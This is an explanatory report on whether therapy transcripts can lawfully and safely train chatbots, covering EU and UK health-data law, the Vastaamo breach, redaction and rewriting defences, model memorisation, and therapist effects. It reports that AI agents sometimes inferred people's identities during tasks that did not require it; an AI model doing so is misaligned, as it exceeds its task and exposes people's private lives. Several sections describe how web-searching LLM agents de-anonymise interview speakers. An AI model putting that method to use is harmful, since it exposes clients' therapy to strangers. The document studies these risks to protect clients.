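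A developer will apply to a national "health data access body" for a permit. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the developer won't need each person's consent, because the system is based on the public interest. People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, though countries may override an opt-out in exceptional cases. A therapy client who knows the system exists can opt out herself, whereas only her therapist can switch off SimplePractice's default.

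The regulation covers data from electronic health records, which could include transcripts that a clinic stores in them. Approved users will work in a secure computing environment and may take out only non-personal data, so a developer would probably have to show that a model trained there is anonymous before removing it. Individuals and very small businesses are generally exempt from supplying data, which should exempt most solo therapists. The transcripts that become available are therefore likely to come from hospitals, large clinics and online services.

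### The digital omnibus

The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. It would have narrowed the definition of personal data and made AI training easier to justify. As of early December 2026, none of these changes to the GDPR is law.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). It would let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest and give people a right to object (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position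 in February 2027, and negotiations on a final text can begin only after that. The campaign group noyb says it has analysed more than 1,000 privacy amendments proposed by members of Parliament (noyb, *Ranking*, 2026).

For therapy transcripts, the most important proposal is a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. The Council supports it with extra safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Commission designed the exception mainly for sensitive data that end up in a large training set despite efforts to keep them out, so it would be a poor fit for a collection consisting only of therapy sessions. The Council also wants a definition of scientific research based on general principles, with some exemptions for researchers, which could matter more to a developer who works with a university.

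### Confidentiality in the United Kingdom

The UK's version of the GDPR has the same basic structure, including the ban on using health data unless an exception applies. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirms that commercial research can count as scientific research, and that people may consent to a broad area of research when researchers can't yet specify every project.

British developers also have to satisfy the common-law duty of confidentiality, which judges developed long before data protection law. It applies when someone shares information and can expect the listener to keep it private, as a client does in therapy. A clinic may disclose that information only with the client's consent, under a legal requirement or power, or where there is an overriding public interest. An NHS trust could have a valid research basis under the GDPR and still breach a patient's confidence by sharing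 transcripts of her sessions.

Clinicians can usually infer consent when they share information for a patient's own care, but not when they share it to develop software. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave the AI company DeepMind records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app for detecting kidney injury. In 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the law, partly because patients would not have expected this use. Training a chatbot on therapy sessions would be even further from the patient's own care.

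In England and Wales, an applicant can ask for the duty of confidentiality to be set aside under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, a panel that includes lay members, advises on each application. The Health Research Authority then decides on research projects, and the health secretary decides on other uses. The applicant must have a medical purpose, show a benefit to patients or the public, and explain why neither getting consent nor using anonymous data would be practicable. Patients in England can register a national opt-out, which normally applies to data released this way. An approved applicant must still comply with data protection law.

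Like the American research waiver, section 251 would suit a study of old sessions better than a project that needs transcripts from current clients.

The duty of confidence doesn't prevent the use of truly anonymous information. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held that pharmacists would not breach confidence by selling prescription data without patients' names to a company, Source Informatics, because the patients' privacy was not at risk. Whether this also covers therapy transcripts depends on how anonymous they are, and conversations are much harder to anonymise than prescriptions.

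ieso, a British company, relied on patients' agreement and de-identification. It provides cognitive behavioural therapy paid for by the NHS, in which client and therapist type to each other during an appointment, so every session leaves a transcript. In its published research, ieso says that patients agreed to its terms when they registered, including the use of de-identified data for audit and research. Its researchers have used more than 90,000 sessions to study which things therapists say go with improvement.

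The terms named research as a use, so patients received better notice than in most of the American arrangements. Still, accepting terms in order to start treatment would be a weak form of explicit consent under the GDPR. ieso would have a firmer legal basis if it relied on the research exception or if the data were truly anonymous. Agreement to research also does not clearly cover use in a commercial product, such as an automated therapist.

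### The Vastaamo leak

A data breach in Finland helps explain why the rules on health data are strict. In November 2018 Aleksanteri Kivimäki broke into the computer system of Vastaamo, a chain of psychotherapy clinics, and downloaded its patient database. He later published information about some 33,000 people, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026). He demanded money from the company and then from patients, threatening to release details of their therapy.

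The news agency AP reported in 2024 that about 24,000 people had filed complaints with the police, a national record. That year a court convicted Kivimäki of nearly 21,000 attempts at aggravated blackmail and more than 9,200 offences of spreading private information, and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. In February 2026 an appeal court raised the sentence to six years and 11 months. In July the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal, by which time he was free and apparently abroad. Police have been told to arrest him, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker Vastaamo breach*.

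Finland's data protection authority fined Vastaamo €608,000 for failures that included poor security, but the company had already gone bankrupt. Piiroinen (2026) reports in *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon* that victims can receive €1,000 to €2,000 for their suffering, depending on how sensitive their therapy details were. This is a small amount for someone whose family or employer can still find the records online.

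The stolen records contained therapists' notes, whereas word-for-word transcripts would have given a blackmailer the patients' own words. The records also included names and contact details. A well-prepared training set would leave these out, so a thief who stole only the de-identified copies would have to identify the patients before blackmailing them. The case is therefore strongest as a warning about companies that keep original transcripts to make training data later.

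## Can a therapy transcript be made anonymous?

Removing names, places and dates hides a client from many strangers, but not from people who know her. AI systems that search the web can now identify some speakers from interviews that lack these details. Researchers have shown this mainly for people with public careers, and nobody appears to have published a test on therapy clients. Heavier rewriting protects people much better but loses some of the content. Training adds a separate risk, because a model can repeat parts of the transcripts it was trained on.

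### What is left after redaction

Suppose the woman in the car tells her therapist how she lost her job:

> "I taught chemistry at Fairmont High, and on Sundays I played the organ at St Anne's. Then in March the district closed the school, the same week Megan had her twins. Everyone was at Mercy Hospital with balloons, and I was carrying boxes of beakers out to my car."

A researcher or a program would replace the identifying words with labels, much as Ong and colleagues did:

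> "I taught chemistry at [SCHOOL], and on Sundays I played the organ at [CHURCH]. Then in [DATE] the district closed the school, the same week [SISTER] had her twins. Everyone was at [HOSPITAL] with balloons, and I was carrying boxes of beakers out to my car."

The new version names nobody, but anyone who worked at the school would recognise her. The local news probably reported the closure, so a stranger could find the school, the town and the date.

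A rough calculation with invented frequencies shows how quickly such facts narrow a population. The United States has about 130 million adult women. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of them teaches high-school chemistry or did until recently, 1 in 1,000 plays the organ in a church, and 1 in 50 lost a job in the past year because her workplace closed. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of women who fit all of them is

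$$130{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{50} = 0.26$$

The client certainly fits, and with an expected number this low, there is about a 77% chance that nobody else does. Facts about a person's life are often related, which makes the calculation less reliable. If organists were ten times as common among chemistry teachers as among other women, the expected number would be 2.6. But the passage also mentions the twins, and if 1 woman in 1,000 has a sister who had twins in the past year, the number falls to 0.0026. These details come from about 50 words, and an hour of therapy contains thousands.

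A description that fits just one person identifies them only if the same details also appear with a name attached, in a source the searcher can consult. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data*, therefore start by asking which details in health records overlap with outside sources. The closure of a school is reported in the news, but only the people who were there remember the boxes of beakers.

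Nobody can properly calculate the risk of re-identification for a large collection of transcripts. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, point out that a table of data has known columns, but nobody knows which facts a text contains until someone reads it or a program extracts them. They give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift.

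Facts about a client also accumulate over a course of treatment. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* analyses Alexander Street sessions from only 37 clients, who average about 44 sessions each. Their personal details were removed under HIPAA rules, but a reader who follows one client through 44 sessions could still learn a great deal about that client's life.

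Redaction software is good at the narrower task of finding names and numbers. According to Ford and colleagues, the best programs catch 97 to 99% of identifiers in medical text, though an older one caught at most 76% when researchers moved it to another language. Some programs replace real names with invented ones instead of labels, so a reader can't tell which names are real ones the software missed. Invented names can also help training. *Psy-Insight* (2025), a counselling dataset, reports that blanking out names made its fine-tuned models worse, and uses stand-ins such as "Mary" and "Smith" instead.

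Outsiders often can't check how well transcripts have been de-identified. Eleos Health de-identified its sessions with its own models, and Mor Naim and colleagues had no access to the originals. SimplePractice (2026) tells customers that nobody can link de-identified information back to a specific person. That claim is too strong for a transcript of someone talking about her life for an hour, even if the transcript meets the legal standard.

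### Identifying people from interviews

The experiments closest to a test on therapy transcripts used interviews about work. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, without direct identifiers, in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary language models with web search to link six of 24 interviews in which scientists described particular projects to published work. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, later identified nine of 33 scientists in the same collection.

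Both studies chose scientists who had talked about their research, so their rates are weak evidence about everyone else. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four attempts. They found 43 matches, or 3.4%, and the rate was higher among scientists than among other professionals. The true rate could be higher, because they used a small model for most of the work and set a strict standard for matches. Some matches could also be wrong, since no interviewee confirmed them.

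To measure success properly, Wen and Li needed interviews whose speakers' identities they already knew. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for question-and-answer sessions and had linked to public pages about themselves. A language model used those pages to write an eight-question interview for each person, describing employers and published works without naming them. Reviewers then removed remaining identifiers. Human judges could not tell the interviews from real ones; they scored 49.3%, and guessing would give 50%.

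Wen and Li then asked models in 15 configurations to name the speakers, excluding search results from the forum. The best five succeeded on 47 to 48% of the interviews. Even without web access, three models could name 15 to 28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training. The models' confidence ratings also helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Among the six best models with web access, 89 to 97% of the answers marked as high-confidence were correct, compared with 18 to 45% of all answers. Someone working through thousands of transcripts could therefore use these ratings to discard most of the wrong answers.

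Next, the researchers masked any remaining named entities, such as people, places and organisations, with Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that many researchers use. In a test on 143 interviews, at least one of 12 configurations still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. At least one configuration had already identified the speaker in every one of these interviews before the masking, so the figure measures how often masking fails to protect people who are already identifiable, not how many people are identifiable after masking. There was also little left to mask, and the masking changed only 0.42% of the characters.

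Replacing details about a speaker with false ones hid the speaker's identity better than removing them. When Wen and Li substituted plausible inventions, the models' average success at identifying the speaker fell from 75% to 34%, and no model could identify the speaker in 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models' outputs pointed out contradictions between the facts but attributed them to transcription errors.

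### How much can rewriting protect?

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, tested several ways of rewriting text on 53 of the Anthropic interviews. They selected interviews whose speakers a web-searching model could already identify or narrow down to a few people. Their own program, AURA, first uses a model with web access to find details that could identify the speaker. It rewrites the text until a model can no longer infer those details, then compares the result with the original to locate the risky passages. It writes several replacements for those passages only and chooses the version that reveals least.

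The researchers then used three models to try to identify the speakers from the rewritten interviews. To measure how much information the rewriting removed, they paired facts about each speaker with things the speaker had said, and used another model to check how many of the 4,758 pairs it could recover.

| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
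| One simple request to a model to anonymise the text | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One detailed request that also lists what to preserve | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| An earlier program that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each speaker | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Controlled random word changes, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
| Controlled random word changes, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

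AURA protected more people than the earlier program and kept more of the content. Most of the gain in privacy seems to come from looking for revealing details specific to each speaker. When AURA used a fixed list of eight attributes, such as age and occupation, the models identified 3 to 14 speakers. The detailed request did worse than the simple one, probably because a model told to preserve more also keeps more clues.

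Changing words at random comes with a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but at the strictest setting it made the text useless. AURA offers no such guarantee, and a future model may identify people whom these three models could not. In Wen and Li's sample, a small model from April 2025 identified 27% of the speakers after masking, while a larger one from July 2026 identified 79%.

Losing about a quarter of the content may matter less for training a chatbot than for social research. A model can learn how to respond to shame whether the client taught chemistry or physics, but the therapist's replies have to fit what the client says. If a program turns the sister's twins into a promotion, a later remark about sleepless nights no longer makes sense. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a review of de-identification by language models, warns that the models sometimes change clinically relevant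 facts. None of these interview studies trained a counselling model on rewritten text, so the effect on training is unknown.

### Do these results apply to therapy clients?

The interview speakers were easier to find than most clients would be. Across the 15 configurations in *AgentDoxx*, the models correctly and confidently named an average of 51% of the professors, who have staff pages and publications, and 6% of the actors, who share their film credits with large casts. The models had more trouble finding the right name than recognising it. Once it appeared in the search results, they chose it 91% of the time. A client who talks mainly about her marriage may have no public page that matches what she says.

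People leave public traces of their private lives in obituaries, local news and their own posts. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that AI agents can piece together an identity from details that reveal little individually, sometimes during a task that did not require it. A researcher who only asks an agent to study a transcript might therefore learn whose it is. Wrong guesses can also do harm, because they link an uninvolved person to someone else's therapy.

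People close to a client are probably a greater danger to her anonymity than strangers. Her former husband doesn't need a search engine to recognise an argument he took part in, and her old headteacher would know which chemistry teacher played the organ. If a collection became public, either of them could find her session from a few remembered words. The interview experiments don't test this risk.

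Lim and Kim (2026), in *Anonpsy*, do consider people with inside knowledge. They worked with 90 case histories from a psychiatric teaching book. Their program breaks each history into symptoms, treatments and events, and records their connections and order. It changes the circumstances around the symptoms but keeps their order and the diagnosis, then writes a new history. For the woman in the car, it might keep the loss of work and the avoidance that followed, but make her a bookkeeper who leaves a cousin's wedding early.

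Five psychiatrists each compared rewritten versions of ten cases with the originals. They rated the risk of identification from 1 to 5, where 3 meant a knowledgeable insider could plausibly recognise the patient. Anonpsy's versions averaged 1.54, compared with 2.80 for versions the same language model rewrote without the structured breakdown. In a separate test, psychiatrists could diagnose the Anonpsy cases about as well as the originals.

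The psychiatrists did not know the patients, so they could only guess what someone who did, such as a former husband, would notice. One rewritten case still seemed recognisable because the program had to keep a rare diagnosis, Lyme disease. The approach would also be harder to apply to a transcript. A case history is one author's orderly account, but in a session the therapist repeats the client's exact words, so every invented detail has to fit what both speakers say.

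The closest evidence from therapy itself is much weaker. *Association of Health Care Work With Anxiety and Depression* used clients' messages to their therapists, after software had removed names, places and dates. Researchers could still tell from the text which clients worked in health care, and they compared 820 of them with 820 other clients. Occupation alone is far from enough to identify someone, but it is one of the facts multiplied in the calculation above.

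Some evidence is also reassuring. Ford and colleagues know of no UK patient who has been identified from shared health data. They cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, none involving clinical text. In the one case where the data met a recognised standard of de-identification, the attackers identified about 13 people in 100,000. However, these attacks predate models that search the web, and someone who recognises a former spouse in a dataset is unlikely to report it.

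Presidio, the masking tool that did poorly in the interview experiments, is already used on therapy transcripts. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) transcribed recordings on the research team's own machines and ran Presidio on the text before analysing it. This seems reasonable for transcripts that stay with a research team, but it would be a poor basis for publishing them.

### What can a trained model give away?

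A company may keep every transcript private and still release a model that has memorised parts of them. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of memorisation in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors, leaving the patients' names in the notes. They then gave the model various facts about a patient and asked it to write a note.

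The researchers first gave the model facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age, job and number of children. It revealed almost nothing, and did no better than chance at recovering six sensitive diagnoses. When they then gave it the details on an appointment reminder (the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor and the practice), 95.9% of the notes it wrote contained at least one long passage copied from the patient's real records.

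The model also recovered some diagnoses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.91 for abortion, 0.82 for HIV, 0.78 for bipolar disorder and 0.68 for post-traumatic stress disorder, but only 0.58 for depression. It did much worse on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so memorisation explains much of the result. An appointment reminder left at home would give a patient's husband all the information needed for this test.

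The copying was less serious than it looks, because 36% of the copied text was standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. Doctors also paste text from one note into the next, and models memorise repeated passages more easily. Therapy transcripts contain little pasted text, though clients often retell the same events.

De-identified transcripts should be safer still, since a model that never saw the client's name can't connect it with her story, though someone who already knew part of the story might be able to prompt the model with that instead. Ronaghi and colleagues leave de-identified text to future work. They also tested the model before the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot. That training might suppress copying, or it might make the model more likely to answer intrusive questions.

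A model fine-tuned on a smaller collection can also leak its training data. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), researchers collected 10,000 outputs from a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on hospital records. The outputs contained 3,192 pieces of protected health information, and sensitive facts such as histories of drug and alcohol use. Researchers disagree about whether small datasets increase or reduce memorisation. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (2025) warns that small mental health datasets contain many unusual records, which models are prone to memorise. But *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning on a small specialised dataset may reduce memorisation, without removing the risk.

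Someone with access to a model can also test whether a particular text was in its training data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a method that detects 14% of training texts while wrongly flagging only 1 in 1,000 others. Earlier methods detected 1.8%. An attacker must already have the text to test it, so he would learn little about a client's secrets. The method could be more useful to a client who has kept her messages and wants to know whether a company trained on them, but because it misses 86% of training texts, a negative result would not prove that the company hadn't.

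### Which defence protects against what?

Rewriting protects the client from people who read the transcript and from a model that memorises it, because the model learns the invented details. The program that does the rewriting must read the original, so it has to run somewhere safe, as it did for MentalChat16K. With AURA, open models that a clinic could run itself did about as well as a commercial one. But AURA's step for finding revealing details also searches the web, so a clinic would have to make sure the searches didn't disclose the client's story.

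Differentially private training works on the model instead of the text. The developer limits how far any one example can change the model and adds random noise to each change. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

where $D$ is the full collection, $D'$ is the same collection without one record, $M$ is the training procedure and $S$ is any set of models that could result. The inequality also holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, including the record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The model therefore can't depend much on that record, whatever an attacker already knows.

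The guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If each session is a record, the bound for a client with 44 sessions is $e^{44}$, which is too large to provide meaningful protection. Developers would have to treat everything from one client as a single record, which requires more noise. They would also have to track which sessions came from the same client, and companies that delete the link between transcript and client may not be able to do that.

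Differential privacy doesn't stop an employee from reading the transcripts, and it can make the model worse. In *Unintended Memorization*, it sometimes reduced leakage more than the other defences, but its results were unstable and depended heavily on the settings. Methods that adjust a model after training offered a more consistent balance between privacy and usefulness. *TRAP* (2026) reports a newer defence that reduced the worst leaks with little downside in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its tests used student essays, invented job applications and clinical case reports, none of which resemble an hour of dialogue.

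Another option is federated learning, in which each clinic trains a copy of the model on its own transcripts and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a coordinator, who combines them. This avoids creating a central store of sessions that someone like the Vastaamo hacker could steal, though each clinic still has to protect its own. The combined model can still memorise what clients said, which is why *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026) pairs federated learning with differential privacy. The clinics also need computers and staff who can run the training, which rules out most therapists who work alone.

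Secure research environments protect text by controlling who sees it. Ford and colleagues compare them to a reference library, where approved researchers read the material on site and can't take it home. The custodian checks each project, trains the researchers, stops them from bringing in other data, and inspects results before they leave. One such system, CRIS, holds mental health records from a part of London with about 1.3 million residents. Patients helped design its rules, and a patient-led committee reviews applications. Researchers have used CRIS for more than 300 publications.

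Ford and colleagues estimate the risk in such an environment by multiplying three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it among the invented names, and that the attacker gets in at all. They conclude that the risk is close to zero. Some of them work for the organisations they describe. Their formula also leaves out the risk that an unusual life story could identify someone, which they discuss elsewhere in the paper. Their conclusion therefore depends mostly on keeping attackers out, which these environments seem to do well.

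This arrangement would be harder to apply to a chatbot trained on the transcripts. A custodian can read a table of results before releasing it, but nobody can tell whether a model contains a client's story by reading its billions of parameters. The custodian could require differentially private training and try to extract transcripts from the model before approving it, or let people use the model only inside the environment. Keeping it there would let the custodian withdraw it if someone later found a better attack, which would be impossible once people had downloaded it.

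## How much do therapists differ in their results?

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate whichever therapists are in its training data. In most large studies, 1% to 8% of the variation in client outcomes is associated with which therapist the client saw, and 5% is the usual round figure. That is enough for clients of a fairly good therapist to improve by almost 3 points more on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire than clients of a fairly poor one. But developers can't easily pick out the better therapists, because therapists' experience, their self-confidence and experts' ratings of their sessions poorly predict whether clients recover.

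*A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1974 study in which the psychologist David Ricks compared two therapists who had treated disturbed adolescents. Four of one therapist's 15 patients developed schizophrenia as adults, compared with 11 of the other's 13. The adolescents called the more successful therapist "supershrink". The less successful one had become depressed and had little energy for the most disturbed cases. But comparing two therapists can't show how much therapists generally differ, and one of them may have had harder cases.

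### What a therapist effect of 5% means

Researchers now compare dozens of therapists at once, using a two-level model that treats clients as grouped under therapists. The model splits each client's outcome into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu_{ij} + u_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is how much client $i$ of therapist $j$ improves, and $\mu_{ij}$ is the improvement researchers would expect given the client's starting score, age, employment and so on. The therapist's deviation, $u_j$, is how much better or worse that therapist's clients do than expected, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder.

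Suppose the woman who sat outside her sister's party starts therapy with a PHQ-9 score of 17 and finishes with 8, an improvement of 9 points. Suppose also that people like her improve by 6 points on average, and that her therapist's clients typically improve by 1 point more than expected. The other 2 points come from everything else, such as a new job or a good week before she filled in the last questionnaire.

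Nobody can observe these parts for a single client, but with enough clients and therapists, researchers can estimate how much each part varies. The therapist effect is the ratio

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the therapists' deviations and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the remainder. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average.

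The therapist effect is a share of variance, which is measured in squared units, so it makes differences between therapists look smaller than they are. If the effect is 5% and client outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, therapists' deviations from the average have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22. Clients of a therapist one standard deviation above average therefore do about 0.45 better than clients of a therapist one standard deviation below. Neither therapist is unusual, since about one in six therapists is at least that far from average in each direction.

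*The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* (Saxon, Firth and Barkham, 2016) provides the figures needed to convert this to PHQ-9 points. The study covered 4,034 clients with depression who saw 61 therapists in one English city's National Health Service. The variance was 2.117 between therapists and 34.641 between clients of the same therapist, so the therapist effect was 5.8%. The standard deviation between therapists is the square root of 2.117, or about 1.5 points, so the good and the poor therapist in the example would differ by 2.9 points.

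The gap between the two therapists is smaller than the 5 points clinicians usually count as meaningful for one person, but it is an average over all their clients. Therabot's users improved by 3.7 points more than people on a waiting list. The kind of therapy mattered less in the English data, where clients of CBT therapists improved by 0.8 points more than similar clients of counsellors.

Individual results still overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen client of the good therapist would have improved more than a randomly chosen client of the poor therapist about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A single transcript of a client who recovered is therefore weak evidence that the therapist was good.

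Saxon and colleagues could distinguish only 18 of their 61 therapists from the average. Clients of the eight best improved by 9.9 points and 64% recovered, while clients of the ten worst improved by 4.2 points and 26% recovered. These figures somewhat exaggerate the true gap, because the researchers chose the two groups by their results, and extreme results tend to be partly due to luck.

A large benefit can also account for only a small share of the variation in outcomes. Across trials of therapy for depression, clients end up 0.72 standard deviations better off than people in comparison groups, according to *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* (2026), a post on Replication Index, a researcher's blog, about a large meta-analysis. In a trial with two equal groups, a benefit of that size accounts for only about 11% of the variation. Few people would call therapy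 pointless on that basis, and the 5% associated with the therapist shouldn't be dismissed for being small either.

### Why do the estimates vary so much?

The 5% figure comes mainly from a 2013 meta-analysis by Scott Baldwin and Zac Imel, which Johns and colleagues summarise. The meta-analysis combined 46 studies covering 1,218 therapists and 14,519 clients. The average was about 3% in clinical trials and 7% in routine care. Johns and colleagues then reviewed 20 newer studies and again found an average of 5%, though individual results ranged from 0.2% to 29%.

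Some of the most informative studies come from the Netherlands. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* (Mehta, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a trial that compared CBT with psychodynamic therapy, which explores the relationship patterns behind a client's depression. *Disentangling the Therapist Effect* (Janse, Geurtzen and colleagues, 2024) studied brief therapy at a large provider.

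Several other studies found almost no difference between therapists. *Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression* (Feliciano, Staples and colleagues, 2026) covers CBT over the internet. *Heterogeneity of Treatment Outcomes Across Therapists and Sites* (Petter, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) uses a German trial for chronic depression. *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions* (Ali, Littlewood and colleagues, 2014) covers short, simple treatments in Leeds, such as guided self-help. *Implementation of Cognitive Therapy for PTSD in routine clinical care* (Ehlers, Grey and colleagues, 2013) covers people in London with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

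| Study | Treatment | Therapists | Clients | Therapist effect on symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxon and colleagues | CBT or counselling | 61 | 4,034 | 5.8% |
| Mehta and colleagues | CBT or psychodynamic therapy | 59 | 254 | 3–8% |
| Janse and colleagues | Brief mixed therapy | 68 | 5,582 | 2.1–2.6% |
| Feliciano and colleagues | Internet CBT | 44 | 8,145 | 1.4–1.5% |
| Petter and colleagues | Two therapies for chronic depression | 79 | 255 | 1.1% |
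| Ali and colleagues | Guided self-help and similar | 38 | 1,376 | 0–1.3% |
| Ehlers and colleagues | Cognitive therapy for PTSD | 34 | 330 | None found |

Part of the explanation is that therapists seem to differ most when clients are hardest to help. Johns and colleagues describe a 2012 English study in which the therapist effect ranged from 1% to 10%, depending on how severe clients' problems were. In Saxon and colleagues' data, it was 2% for clients who came twice and 40% for those who came 20 times or more. The 40% is a rough figure because relatively few clients came that often, but a therapist has more chance to help or hinder in 20 sessions than in two. The people in Leeds had mild to moderate problems and usually came fewer than eight times.

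Treatment manuals may also narrow the differences. In the Dutch trial, CBT therapists followed a detailed plan for each session, while psychodynamic therapists worked more freely from general principles. The therapist effect was 10–16% in psychodynamic therapy, depending on the questionnaire, and 2–6% in CBT. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a manual may improve weaker therapists' results but hold back those who do best when they improvise. If so, transcripts from a trial with a strict manual would give a model examples of more even quality, and perhaps fewer outstanding ones.

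The evidence for this is thin. The difference between the two therapies was statistically significant on only one of three measures. All 24 CBT therapists were psychologists, whereas most of the 35 psychodynamic therapists were psychiatrists or training to be, so profession could explain some of the difference. The trauma therapists in London fit the idea better. They had shared training and weekly supervision, and their clients' symptoms improved about equally.

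A therapist's deviation also includes anything about the clients that the researchers failed to measure. If a clinic sends its most complicated cases to a senior therapist, she may look mediocre even if she is very good. Random assignment would solve this, but few services use it. Janse and colleagues came fairly close, because their provider gave clients to whoever was free, and they found only 2.1–2.6%. The Leeds service assigned clients the same way. Both low figures suggest that part of the usual 5% comes from how clients are assigned, although both services also offered brief treatment, which could lower the figures too.

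Chance also affects therapists' average results, especially in trials, where each therapist sees few people. The therapists in the Dutch trial averaged 4.3 clients each. If the true therapist effect is 5%, only about 18% of the variation in their average results reflects real differences between them, and the rest is chance. With 66 clients each, as in Saxon and colleagues' study, the share rises to 78%. The models allow for this, but their estimates from small caseloads are very uncertain. The German trial's estimate of 1.1% has a plausible range of 0% to 8.1%, so it is consistent with the 5%.

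One unusual therapist can also distort a small study. The highest figure in Johns and colleagues' range, 29%, comes from a trial in which ten therapists treated pregnant women for drug use. The effect disappeared when the researchers left out one therapist. Among the 20 newer studies, those with more therapists tended to report smaller effects. This may mean that small studies are more likely to be published if they find large effects, in which case the true average is a little below 5%.

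Small or selective studies can miss real differences between therapists. *Mapping the relation between trials methodology and practice based evidence* describes a trial run within an ordinary therapy service. The differences between therapists were not significant among the trial's own clients, but they became significant as the researchers added more of the service's other clients and therapists.

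Estimates of the therapist effect can depend on which scores researchers use, even when they study the same trial. Ali and colleagues describe how two teams reanalysed a well-known American trial of treatments for depression. The team that used only scores from before and after treatment found a therapist effect of about 8%, while the team that also used scores from the sessions in between found little or none. Ali and colleagues used scores from every session in their main analysis. Two studies of similar English services compared only the start and end of treatment, and found effects of 6–7% and 9–11%.

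For ordinary face-to-face therapy, 5% therefore seems a reasonable estimate, perhaps slightly high. A large, unselected collection of transcripts will probably include work by many therapists of about average effectiveness and by a fair number who are clearly better or worse.

### Can anyone recognise a good therapist without outcome data?

The developers of ChatCounselor collected their recordings from accredited and experienced counsellors, but studies give little support for selecting counsellors by experience. Older research compared beginners with veterans, who may also differ in other ways because some therapists leave the profession. In *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) instead followed the same 170 therapists for almost five years on average, during which they saw 6,591 clients. The therapists' results got very slightly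 worse over time, though some individuals improved.

*Does practice really make perfect?* (Germer, Weyrich and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with other therapists and again found largely no link between experience and results. One likely reason is that therapists often get no feedback on whether their decisions were right, as Goldberg and colleagues point out in an article for the Society of Clinical Psychology. When a client stops coming, for example, the therapist may not know whether the client recovered or gave up. In a study Goldberg also worked on, therapists at an agency that regularly showed them their clients' results did improve slightly.

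Experience may matter more for particular tasks. In London, therapists who had treated 12 or fewer people with the trauma therapy had more clients drop out than their more experienced colleagues did. But a therapist's job title or years in practice do not show whether they have the relevant experience.

Therapists' opinions of themselves are even less useful. Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012), in *An investigation of self-assessment bias in mental health providers*, asked clinicians to compare their own skill with that of others in their profession. A quarter placed themselves at about the 90th percentile and nobody rated themselves below average, so some of them must have been wrong. A developer who invited therapists to contribute their best work would get many confident offers and have little basis for choosing among them.

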